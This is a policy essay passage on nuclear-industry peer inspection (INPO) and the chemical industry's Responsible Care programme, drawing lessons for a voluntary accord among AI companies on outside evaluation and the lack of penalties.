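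In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did this because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. INPO graded each plant and showed the grades to the assembled chief executives. Poor grades could also raise a company's insurance costs.

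Peer pressure didn't always work. Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's two top executives soon left. Companies had more reason to heed INPO's warnings because a regulator could close a plant that ignored them.

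The industry's safety record improved greatly. In 2010, INPO's president, James Ellis, testified that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none, and that the accident rate among workers had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and the regulator had tightened its rules over the same period, so they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO also missed some serious problems, including a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, and the regulator had missed it too.

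The chemical industry had a far worse accident in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. But for well over a decade, the association did not require outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

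Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined Responsible Care's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using pollution records from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence suggested they reduced it more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

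However, the same two economists estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69%. Companies had not joined at random, so the true effects on pollution and accidents could be larger or smaller than estimated.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Shared awareness of danger may have been enough to make companies protect themselves but not other people.

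If AI companies behave in the same way, a programme that relies on awareness would probably do more to prevent the theft of their models than to prevent those models from harming outsiders. The White House accord requires outside auditors or evaluators, whereas Responsible Care only began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. Like the early Responsible Care programme, the accord has no penalties.

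INPO is a more encouraging example, but AI companies would find it hard to copy. In 1979, most American nuclear operators were utilities with regional monopolies, so they could share safety methods without losing customers to each other. A regulator already licensed every reactor and could shut one down, whereas no American agency licenses frontier AI models.
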